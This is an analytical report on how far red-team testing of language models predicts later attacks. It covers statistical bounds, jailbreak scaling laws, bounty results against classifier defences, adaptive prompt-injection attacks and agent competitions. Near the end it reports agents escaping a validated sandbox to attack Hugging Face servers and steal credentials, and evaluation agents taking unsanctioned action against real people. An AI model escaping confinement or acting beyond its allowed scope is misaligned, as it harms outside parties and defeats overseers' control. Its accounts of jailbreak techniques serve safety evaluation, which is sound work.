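Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor when they don't know its trigger, but they have a fair chance of finding weaknesses that many different prompts expose. If they attack a model repeatedly and every attempt fails, they can calculate how common such weaknesses could still be, provided later attackers' attempts resemble their own.

### What clean tests show if attackers resemble testers

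Suppose testers and attackers draw independent attempts from the same pool, which is the premise that Spelda and Stritecky's argument seems to need, and that a share p of the pool works. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, one looks for the value that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 attempts that all fail, the bound is therefore about 0.1%. If the true success rate were higher than that, all 3,000 attempts would fail less than one time in twenty.

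The bound doesn't give the chance that later attempts will also fail. To calculate that, one needs a belief about p from before the tests. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all these values, the chance that the first n attempts fail is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n + q attempts all fail is 1/(n + q + 1). Dividing the chance for n + q attempts by the chance for n attempts gives the probability that the next q attempts fail, given that the first n did:

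(n + 1) / (n + q + 1)

Suppose attackers make a million attempts after release. If their success rate is at the upper bound of 0.1%, about 1,000 attempts would be expected to succeed. By the formula, the chance that none succeed is 3,001 / 1,003,001, or about 0.3%. After 3,000 passed tests, we can be 95% confident only that about the next 158 attempts will all fail.

| Clean attempts in testing | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in a million attempts, at the bound | Chance of no success in a million attempts |
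|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 75% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.97% |

The last column depends heavily on the prior. Before testing, a developer might think there is a 50% chance that no attack in the pool works, and spread the other 50% evenly over all values of p. After the same 3,000 clean attempts, this developer should be 99.97% confident that the next million attempts will all fail, instead of 0.3%.

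Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make a similar point about software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. In their example, someone wants to conclude that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. They can reach that conclusion only if they essentially believed it already. It may be reasonable to believe before testing that a short program is perfect if it has a mathematical proof. That belief is much harder to defend for a language model's refusals, given how many models with safety training have turned out to have jailbreaks.

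### How much testing a very low failure rate demands

Engineers ran into the limits of this kind of evidence decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

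Littlewood and Strigini's rule is that a program that has run for some period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for at least as long again, if we have no other information about it. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion such hours.

Finding and repairing faults makes a program more reliable, but each improvement takes longer than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054 units, less than four times as long, but total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once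 in 5,000 years of running.

Red teaming probably has the same pattern, since the attacks that work most often are the ones testers are likely to find and train against first. A repair can also create a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. This is another reason for a developer to restart the count of clean attempts after retraining.

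Butler and Finelli allow an exception that partly applies to language models. If a system receives only one input a month in use, but testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they could check it against the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days. A developer can also test a language model quickly by running many copies at once, so a few million automated attempts are feasible. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests practical. They add that the main doubt then becomes whether testers can trust the testing equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

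But a public chatbot receives far more than one input a month. Under the uniform prior, a developer who wants 95% confidence that no attack will succeed needs about 19 times as many clean attempts in testing as attackers will make after release. For a million attacks, that means 19 million clean tests. Even then, the developer would be assuming that testers' and attackers' attempts come from the same pool.

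### Whether testers must know where the errors are

Symons and Horner, the philosophers whose argument Spelda and Stritecky apply to red teaming, doubt that statistics of this kind are valid for complex software at all. Their 2019 paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, gives the example of a 1,000-line program with a two-way choice every ten lines. The program has 2^100 possible paths, or about 10^30, and testing them all at one path per second would take more than 10^13 lifetimes of the universe.

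Symons and Horner argue that testing a sample is no solution either, because conventional statistics requires errors to behave like random variables, and nobody can ensure this for every program of interest. Running a program for a long time yields statistics about its behaviour during that time, but these may not show how errors are distributed in the program itself. *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (Symons and Horner, 2016) made the broader claim that conventional statistics can't characterize the error distribution of any but the smallest or most trivial software systems. The 2019 paper restricts the conclusion to "some software systems of interest".

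This is a serious obstacle to locating a program's errors, but the 3/n bound doesn't require knowing where they are. Butler and Finelli explain that a program's faults are fixed from the start, and its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random. If testers draw prompts at random from the same source as users, the share that fail is a sound estimate of the failure rate for those users, however unevenly the errors are scattered, just as a pollster can estimate a party's support in a city from a random sample of residents without knowing which streets its voters live on.

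Ashmore (2014) also defends measurement, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

Symons and Horner's objection is stronger when the source of the inputs changes. A tester who doesn't know how the errors are distributed can't use the failure rate for one group of users to work out the rate for another. Littlewood and Strigini said much the same about ordinary software in 1993, when nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. The same problem applies to attacks on a language model, because attackers can choose which kinds of input to give it.

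### Attackers who choose and learn

An adaptive attacker violates the assumptions behind the bound in several ways, including by not choosing attacks at random. In Timm and colleagues' experiment, expert combinations of jailbreak techniques were about 26 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 3,000 random attempts had all failed against another model, and experts had the same advantage there, the bound on the experts' success rate would be about 2.6% instead of 0.1%. But nobody can measure this ratio for a technique that doesn't exist yet.

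An attacker's attempts aren't independent either. Each refusal may contain a clue about what to try next, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Successes are linked too. There might be none for months, then thousands in a day after someone posts a working prompt on a public forum, whereas the calculation with a million attempts spreads the 1,000 expected successes evenly over time.

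*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Nasr and colleagues designed attacks in 2025 specifically to counter 12 recently published defences. The defences' original evaluations had reported failure rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Testers can also overcount their attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts count as N only if they differ, which requires some randomness in the attack, the model or its defences. If a model always picks the most likely token, sending it the same prompt 3,000 times amounts to one test.

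A subtler version of this problem arises when testers apply a few attack methods to many requests. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 methods, each applied to 100 requests, the testers have sampled only 30 methods. Even if these were a random sample of the methods attackers will use, the 95% upper bound on the share of methods that work would be about 10%.

### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

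Even if nobody can tell which attempt will succeed, the number of successes may follow a regular curve, in which case testers could use a short test to forecast a longer attack. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues made small random changes to each restricted request, sampled an answer, and repeated this until one attempt worked. Let ASR be the share of requests that they broke within N attempts. They fitted the equation

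−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a particular model. This is called a power law. For an invented example, suppose that 100 attempts break 25% of requests and that b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in N then halves the left-hand side of the equation, so 1,000 attempts break 50% of requests, 10,000 break 71%, and 100,000 break 84%.

The equation fitted the results well for many models, and the researchers used it to forecast success rates from a tenth as many samples. For GPT-4o, however, the success rate showed signs of rising faster than the power law, in which case a forecast would have understated the danger. The automatic classifier also counted some harmless answers as successes. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they repeated plain requests 100 times. Their stricter judge put the success rate at 50%, but their own informal reading put it at 42%.

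The curve rises slowly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of yielding a harmful answer on each attempt, and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average chance is about 5%. If every request had that chance, 100 attempts on each would break 99% of them. With the mixed chances, 100 attempts on each break nearly all of the easy requests and about 1% of the hard ones, or about 50% altogether. When difficulty varies smoothly over a wide range, the average of the curves for individual requests can look like a power law.

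Forecasting therefore requires estimating how the probability of success varies across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), this assumption leads to an exact power law, and researchers have used it to extrapolate from 100 samples to 1,000. The method is weakest for the hardest requests. After 100 attempts, a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of success looks the same as one with no chance, so a forecast for a million attempts depends on the assumed shape of the curve where testers have almost no data.

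Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. They sampled many answers from Llama and OLMo models, with and without adversarial text such as a GCG suffix. For a large number of samples k, the chance that all the answers are safe has one of two forms:

- C × k^(−ν), when there is no attack or a weak one
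- C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk), when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training

Here C, ν and μ are constants. Success approaches 100% slowly under the first form, called polynomial, and much faster under the second, called exponential. If μ is 0.01, the extra factor after 1,000 samples is e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

Halder and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the safest prompts. Without an attack, some prompts are so close to perfectly safe that even a very large number of samples produces no harmful answer. A strong attack gives even the safest prompt some minimum chance of a harmful answer. If that minimum is 1% per sample, the chance that all 1,000 answers are safe is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. In their experiments, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the polynomial form under attack, whereas a stronger GPT model stayed close to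 it.

*Escaping Alignment* disputes both findings. It reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and that the change to exponential growth may result from the limited size of the test collections. Once attackers have broken the 99 easiest requests in a collection of 100, only the hardest one's success probability matters, and the chance that it survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If testers added more requests, some would probably be harder still, and the change would come later. This disagreement matters little for a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a forecast from 1,000 to a million could be badly off if it used the wrong form.

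### Forecasting from the attacker's skill and budget

Another approach is to predict an attack's success from how capable the attacker is compared with the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 language models and had them attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 restricted requests, using four methods that imitate human persuasion.

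The researchers measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They converted each score x into logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's value minus the target's. The median fit across most of the targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the test succeeds on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 8% against one that scores 80%. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also closely matched the results for closed models from OpenAI and Google that were not used to fit it.

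Four early Llama models were much more resistant to attack than the formula would predict from their MMLU-Pro scores, probably because of particular choices in their safety training. Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests too. The formula may also fail if someone trains a weak model specifically to attack others, because its MMLU-Pro score would not reflect its new skill.

Panfilov and colleagues used the fit to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast goes far beyond the data, because they represented a human as an attacker with a score of 89.8%, while their strongest attacking model scored only about 62%. Timm and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. In July 2026, expert attacks often broke two leading models but never the other two. The attacks were different, so they didn't test the forecast directly, but the results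 suggest that knowing a model's general capability is a poor substitute for knowing how its developer protected it.

Attackers also have limited computation, and some attempts take far more of it than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured risk against the amount of computation an attacker uses. They tested ten open-weight models with three attacks: GCG, a language model that rewrites the prompt after each failure, and ready-made templates such as role-play. To succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion, but templates needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose the method would use the templates, so the increase for GCG overstates how much harder the larger model is to attack.

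Safety training had similarly uneven effects. Qwen3-4B has a version with additional safety training, and the share of requests that each attack broke within ten attempts was:

| Attack | Original model | With additional safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

A developer would have concluded that the new version was safer after testing only with the rewriting attack, but less safe after testing only with GCG. These risk-compute curves plot the measured results, without an equation to extend them. They stop at ten attempts and cover models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what a patient attacker could do to a larger model.

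Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, did fit an equation to attack success and computation. They ran four attacks with 200 harmful goals, had GPT-5 score the severity and relevance of each answer from 1 to 10, and fitted the average score at a compute budget B with

score(B) = a + b × (1 − e^(−cB))

The score starts at a, rises quickly at first, and levels off at a + b, at a rate set by c. This formula fitted all four attacks. As in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study, rewriting prompts was much more efficient than GCG. The researchers used models with at most 8 billion parameters and left out those that reason before answering, because their results can vary more with the test procedure.

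An equation of this form must level off, just as the power law for repeated attempts must approach 100%, so the levelling off does not prove that more effort is useless. The average score can also stay nearly flat while an attacker breaks a few more of the hardest requests, which may be the ones that matter most.

### What forecasts add to the argument from hardness

Spelda and Stritecky argue for relying on testing because nobody can efficiently predict a model's mistakes. But these curves suggest that testing is most informative when people can predict attacks, at least in aggregate. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it can use last year's records to set prices if the total number of fires changes little from year to year. If the total were as unpredictable as each fire, those records would be of little use.

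The hardness result concerns only the worst case, so it is compatible with either situation. Developers have to measure to find out which one holds. The evidence so far is that the success rate of a known attack on a known model follows a fairly regular pattern over perhaps a tenfold increase in attempts.

Within that range, a forecast can help a developer decide how many attempts to allow. In the invented power-law example, stopping attackers after 100 attempts instead of 1,000 reduces the share of requests they break from 50% to 25%, and the developer doesn't need to know which prompts would have worked. Attackers can use the same curve to decide how many attempts to pay for.

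A new kind of attack can make the forecast obsolete. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger methods shifted their curve and made it steeper, so attackers could succeed against more capable targets. To forecast the risk for as long as a model is in use, a developer would also have to estimate how often people invent such methods and how much each one helps. None of these equations includes those factors.

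## What adversarial testing has found before and after release

Past tests give some idea of how often people find new attacks and how much work this takes. People have attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that screens inputs and outputs, in several separate campaigns, so we can compare a clean result with what came later.

### Repeated attacks on one defence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) ran an early campaign through HackerOne, a company that organises payments to outsiders who find security flaws. About 183 active participants received a description of the system and tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the classifiers in place, answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that worked on all ten could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted as a success if a language model scored it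 at least half as high for relevant detail as the answer from a model without safeguards.

The participants submitted 113 reports after an estimated 4,720 hours of work. None covered all ten questions, and nine covered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report covered more than five. Even these figures probably overstate the attackers' success, because many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading and contained less useful information than their scores suggested.

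The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which would make it nearly useless as a product. One report also seemed at first to be a complete success, but it resulted from a software error that sent up to 128 tokens of text after a classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a weakness of the classifiers. That is reasonable for measuring the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

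In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic classed as borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. If Anthropic had ended the challenge on the fifth day, it would not have found that people could get past all eight questions.

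The test conditions made attacks easier in two ways. Attackers learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

The bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the challenge produced one, but these results are easier to reconcile than they look. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of such work on average, a group that spends 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the classifiers may have too, but the difference between zero successes and one is small for this amount of testing.

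### What improved in the next version

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported bounty results for the earlier design and three new ones. Participants again tried to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They called it universal if it drew answers to all eight at that level.

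| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which screens prompts and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Screen that reads each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap screen, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system, which also uses the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

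The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks for the earlier design reported spending an average of 27 hours. The one universal jailbreak found for the second design took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. In a month-long trial on real traffic, that system would have refused only 0.05% of requests, so it did not resist attacks by refusing nearly everything, as the prototype had.

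The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single discovered vulnerability. If the final system were as weak as the third one, 198,000 independent attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the earlier design, that would happen about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between campaigns, and the classifiers protected different Claude models.

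According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding one. The assumption that testers and later attackers come from the same pool clearly failed here, and more attempts by the same kind of participant might not have helped much.

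Some jailbreaks also made the model much less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, first asked normally and then put in the form of two attacks like those that had defeated the earlier design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. They consider the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

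### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Most published defences have had much less scrutiny than this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested the 12 defences mentioned earlier. They kept each defence's original test where they could, but replaced the fixed or generic attacks with ones that adjusted to the defence. Some of these attacks were automated, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

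Some of the defences protect agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. Two of these, which give the model extra reminders of the user's task, stopped all but about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, the attacks' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also tested four separate filters. Their search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

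A test of a defence called MELON is directly relevant to Spelda and Stritecky's hope of keeping the safe responses secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the defence secret therefore made attacks somewhat harder, but most still succeeded.

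On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who used only the automated search would therefore have missed vulnerabilities in nearly a third of them. The comparison somewhat favors the people, since there were many of them and only one program, but a released model also faces many attackers.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. Their study therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that breaks became rarer and harder to find. They also mostly attacked research defences one at a time, whereas a company can combine several and monitor its users. They do report that stacking filters did not solve the problem, but they accept that filters are useful against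 unsophisticated attackers.

### A month of attacks on agents

Released models in early 2025 also did badly when they ran as agents and enough people attacked them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 by Gray Swan AI, which runs an online red-teaming platform. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models, some of them unreleased, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make a shopping agent buy a gun for a user it knows is 14. An attack counted as a break if the agent violated the scenario's stated policy. An automated judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

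The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation in the competition. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With a single attempt, these attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Inventing an attack may take a skilled person hours, but anyone who obtains a copy can use it in seconds, often against a model the inventor never tried. The time it takes to invent an attack can therefore be a poor measure of the effort later attackers need.

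There are some signs of progress since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition with 41 types of harmful behaviour, in which no attack succeeded for some combinations of model and behaviour. In the 2025 competition, at least one attack succeeded for every combination. But the later competition used different scenarios, which may have been harder to attack, and finding no successful attack means much more if a thousand people tried than if ten did.

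### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its experts take to break a system. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and testers had to develop a new jailbreak.

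The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure compares two systems on one type of request, although the wording suggests a general trend. UK AISI reports much more limited progress for some developers, for other kinds of misuse and for models with downloadable weights. Davies, who works at the institute, said in a talk that attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said that among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

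These differences explain some of the successful attacks on models that had appeared to do well in testing. Davies describes models that look robust in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests, but whose harmful outputs people post online soon after release. The developer may have tested the heavily defended requests while users tried the others, in which case both results can be correct.

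UK AISI attributes the improvement mainly to work on defences. Using data from the agent competition, it found that models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. This is some of the better evidence for testing and repair, because it suggests that defences improved largely because developers worked on them, not simply because models became more capable.

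In a more recent case, UK AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, even in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check how well the final version resisted attack because the version it received had a configuration problem.

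### A sandbox that had passed its tests

Developers also test the barriers that keep a model from acting on the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents built on an unreleased research model tasks that involved exploiting security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, so it relied on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the agents worked, to confine them.

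According to Kang and Kim's summary of OpenAI's report, the agents then escaped through the sandbox's package registry, which supplied software and was the only component with internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and collected login credentials. Hugging Face described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous agent system from beginning to end. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown weaknesses.

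The breach is weak evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests, because OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and nobody was trying to jailbreak anything. It is a clear example of how a passed test can mislead. Testers can check a sandbox for known ways out and search for new ones, but here hundreds of agents inside the sandbox then searched at once, while working on tasks that required exactly this skill. OpenAI's validation, however thorough, had not found what they found. To know whether a sandbox will hold a particular model, a developer would need testers at least as good at escaping as that model, and the model itself may be the only one available.

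The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem to OpenAI's. It has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Even specialists in such tests can evidently be wrong about what their agents will do.

### Does testing and repair work?

People who think testing can justify release can point out that the best-defended systems have become harder to break. Anthropic's later classifiers had fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than the prototype and refused far fewer harmless requests. UK AISI's experts once needed minutes to break such systems and later needed hours, and the differences between systems seem to follow how much effort developers put into defending them. Neglected systems fail much faster, which would be hard to explain if testing and repair achieved nothing. The delay is useful even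 if every system eventually fails because, UK AISI argues, it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

Sceptics can answer that passed tests have repeatedly failed to predict what a stronger attacker would do. The public challenge went five days without a successful attack. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found. Defences with failure rates near zero broke down when attackers adapted, and hundreds of agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had validated.

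Many of these findings are consistent with each other. Breaking a system can take 40 times as long as it once did and still take only seven hours. That would deter a casual attacker, but hardly a criminal group with a month to spare. A test that finds no successful attack supports a claim about attackers no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Most of the failures involved attackers who were more skilled or more numerous than the testers, or who came later.

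The two sides disagree about whether repairs last. Nasr and colleagues found that training against a collection of known attacks gave little protection against new ones. If that is also true of released models, experts will need a long time to break a newly repaired system at first, because the old methods no longer work, but less once a new method spreads. Times measured soon after each repair could then keep rising without any lasting improvement. But repairs might instead remove whole classes of weakness, which would make new methods harder to find too.

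Testers could find out whether a defence lasts by attacking old systems with new methods. Suppose a developer kept an unaltered copy of a system that took experts seven hours to break in 2025. If other experts using the methods of late 2026 also needed about seven hours, the defence would have been a lasting obstacle. If they needed ten minutes, the original seven hours would mostly have reflected what attackers didn't yet know. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison now because, as Rando and colleagues point out, developers often patch a model as soon as someone reports an attack. A developer could protect users and still allow the comparison by patching the public version and keeping the old one for researchers.

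Testers would also need to report the effort of people who failed. The 27 hours for Anthropic's earlier design is an average for those who succeeded. If 50 people work on a system and one succeeds after 30 hours while the others give up after 40, the average time to success is 30 hours, but the group has worked 1,990 hours in total. The 30 hours is closer to the time a talented attacker needs, and the 1,990 hours is closer to the testing time a developer needs to find the weakness. A comparison between years could mislead if it mixed the two measures, or if the later group was less skilled.

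The most direct evidence of whether testing predicts resistance to attack would come from tracking systems after release. For each system, the developer could publish the hours of testing since the last successful attack, the testers' skill and access, the date of the first serious break in public use, and an estimate of how many people had tried. If testing is informative, systems that went longer without a successful attack in testing should withstand more attacks after release. The list would have to include systems that nobody broke. A break attracts attention when testing had ended without a successful attack, but a year without a break does not, so the cases people remember may make testing look worse than it is. Testing could also look better than it is, because successful attackers have good reason not to disclose what they did.

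Each repair needs a second test by people who have not seen the first attack. If they find another universal jailbreak as quickly as the first group did, the repair blocked one method and left the system about as weak as before, whereas taking ten times as long would show that it did more than block that method. UK AISI already had a time of six hours for GPT-5.5, so a new attempt on the final version would have given at least one such comparison.

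## Errors and incentives in how tests are run and reported

Comparing attacks on different models, or on the same model before and after a repair, only works if testers count successes correctly. Testers often miscount, even when the model behaves the same in testing as in use. Samples may be too small, and judges may mislabel answers. Developers also choose what to test and publish, and they usually have a commercial interest in a good result.

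### Small samples and changing answers

The usual public collections contain only 100 to 500 restricted requests, and some studies use as few as 40, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, a measured rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. If the same attack succeeded on 45% of requests against another model, that model might be no safer.

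Few researchers report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Small technical choices can affect results as much as sample size. Beyer and colleagues ran the automated suffix search GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable ways, varying the template that wraps the user's message, the characters the attack could use, and the numerical precision of the model. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, which contains standing instructions to the model, the rate fell to 47%. Two honest teams could therefore publish very different results for the same attack on the same model.

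Many tests also take only one answer to each request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models and collected 20 answers to each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in sampling). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts did, possibly because of rounding differences in the hardware. A single answer matched the overall verdict 92.4% of the time.

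Some of these changes may be the judge's errors, since the two language models Larsen used as judges agreed on only 89% of the answers he compared. The models he tested were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one of them, the changes were most common where the rules are unclear. Its answers to copyright requests varied a great deal, while its answers about self-harm hardly varied.

Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per prompt. That may be enough to find out what a model usually does, but not what it does rarely. If one answer in 100 is harmful, three answers will all be harmless 97% of the time.

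### Judges that mislabel answers

A judge with a low error rate can still get most of its reported successes wrong. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge catches 80% of the harmful answers but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
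| Harmless answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The tester would report an attack success rate of about 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%, and 71% of the flagged answers would be harmless. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. If the developer then fixed every weakness, the judge would still flag 2% of answers, and a complete repair would look like a modest improvement.

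A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If p is the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and so

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With the right values, this gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1%. But a tester who believed f was 1% would get 2.3%, and one who believed it was 2.5% would get 0.4%. When harm is rare, the correction is only useful if someone has measured f very accurately.

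Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to a request and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has an 87% chance of flagging at least one.

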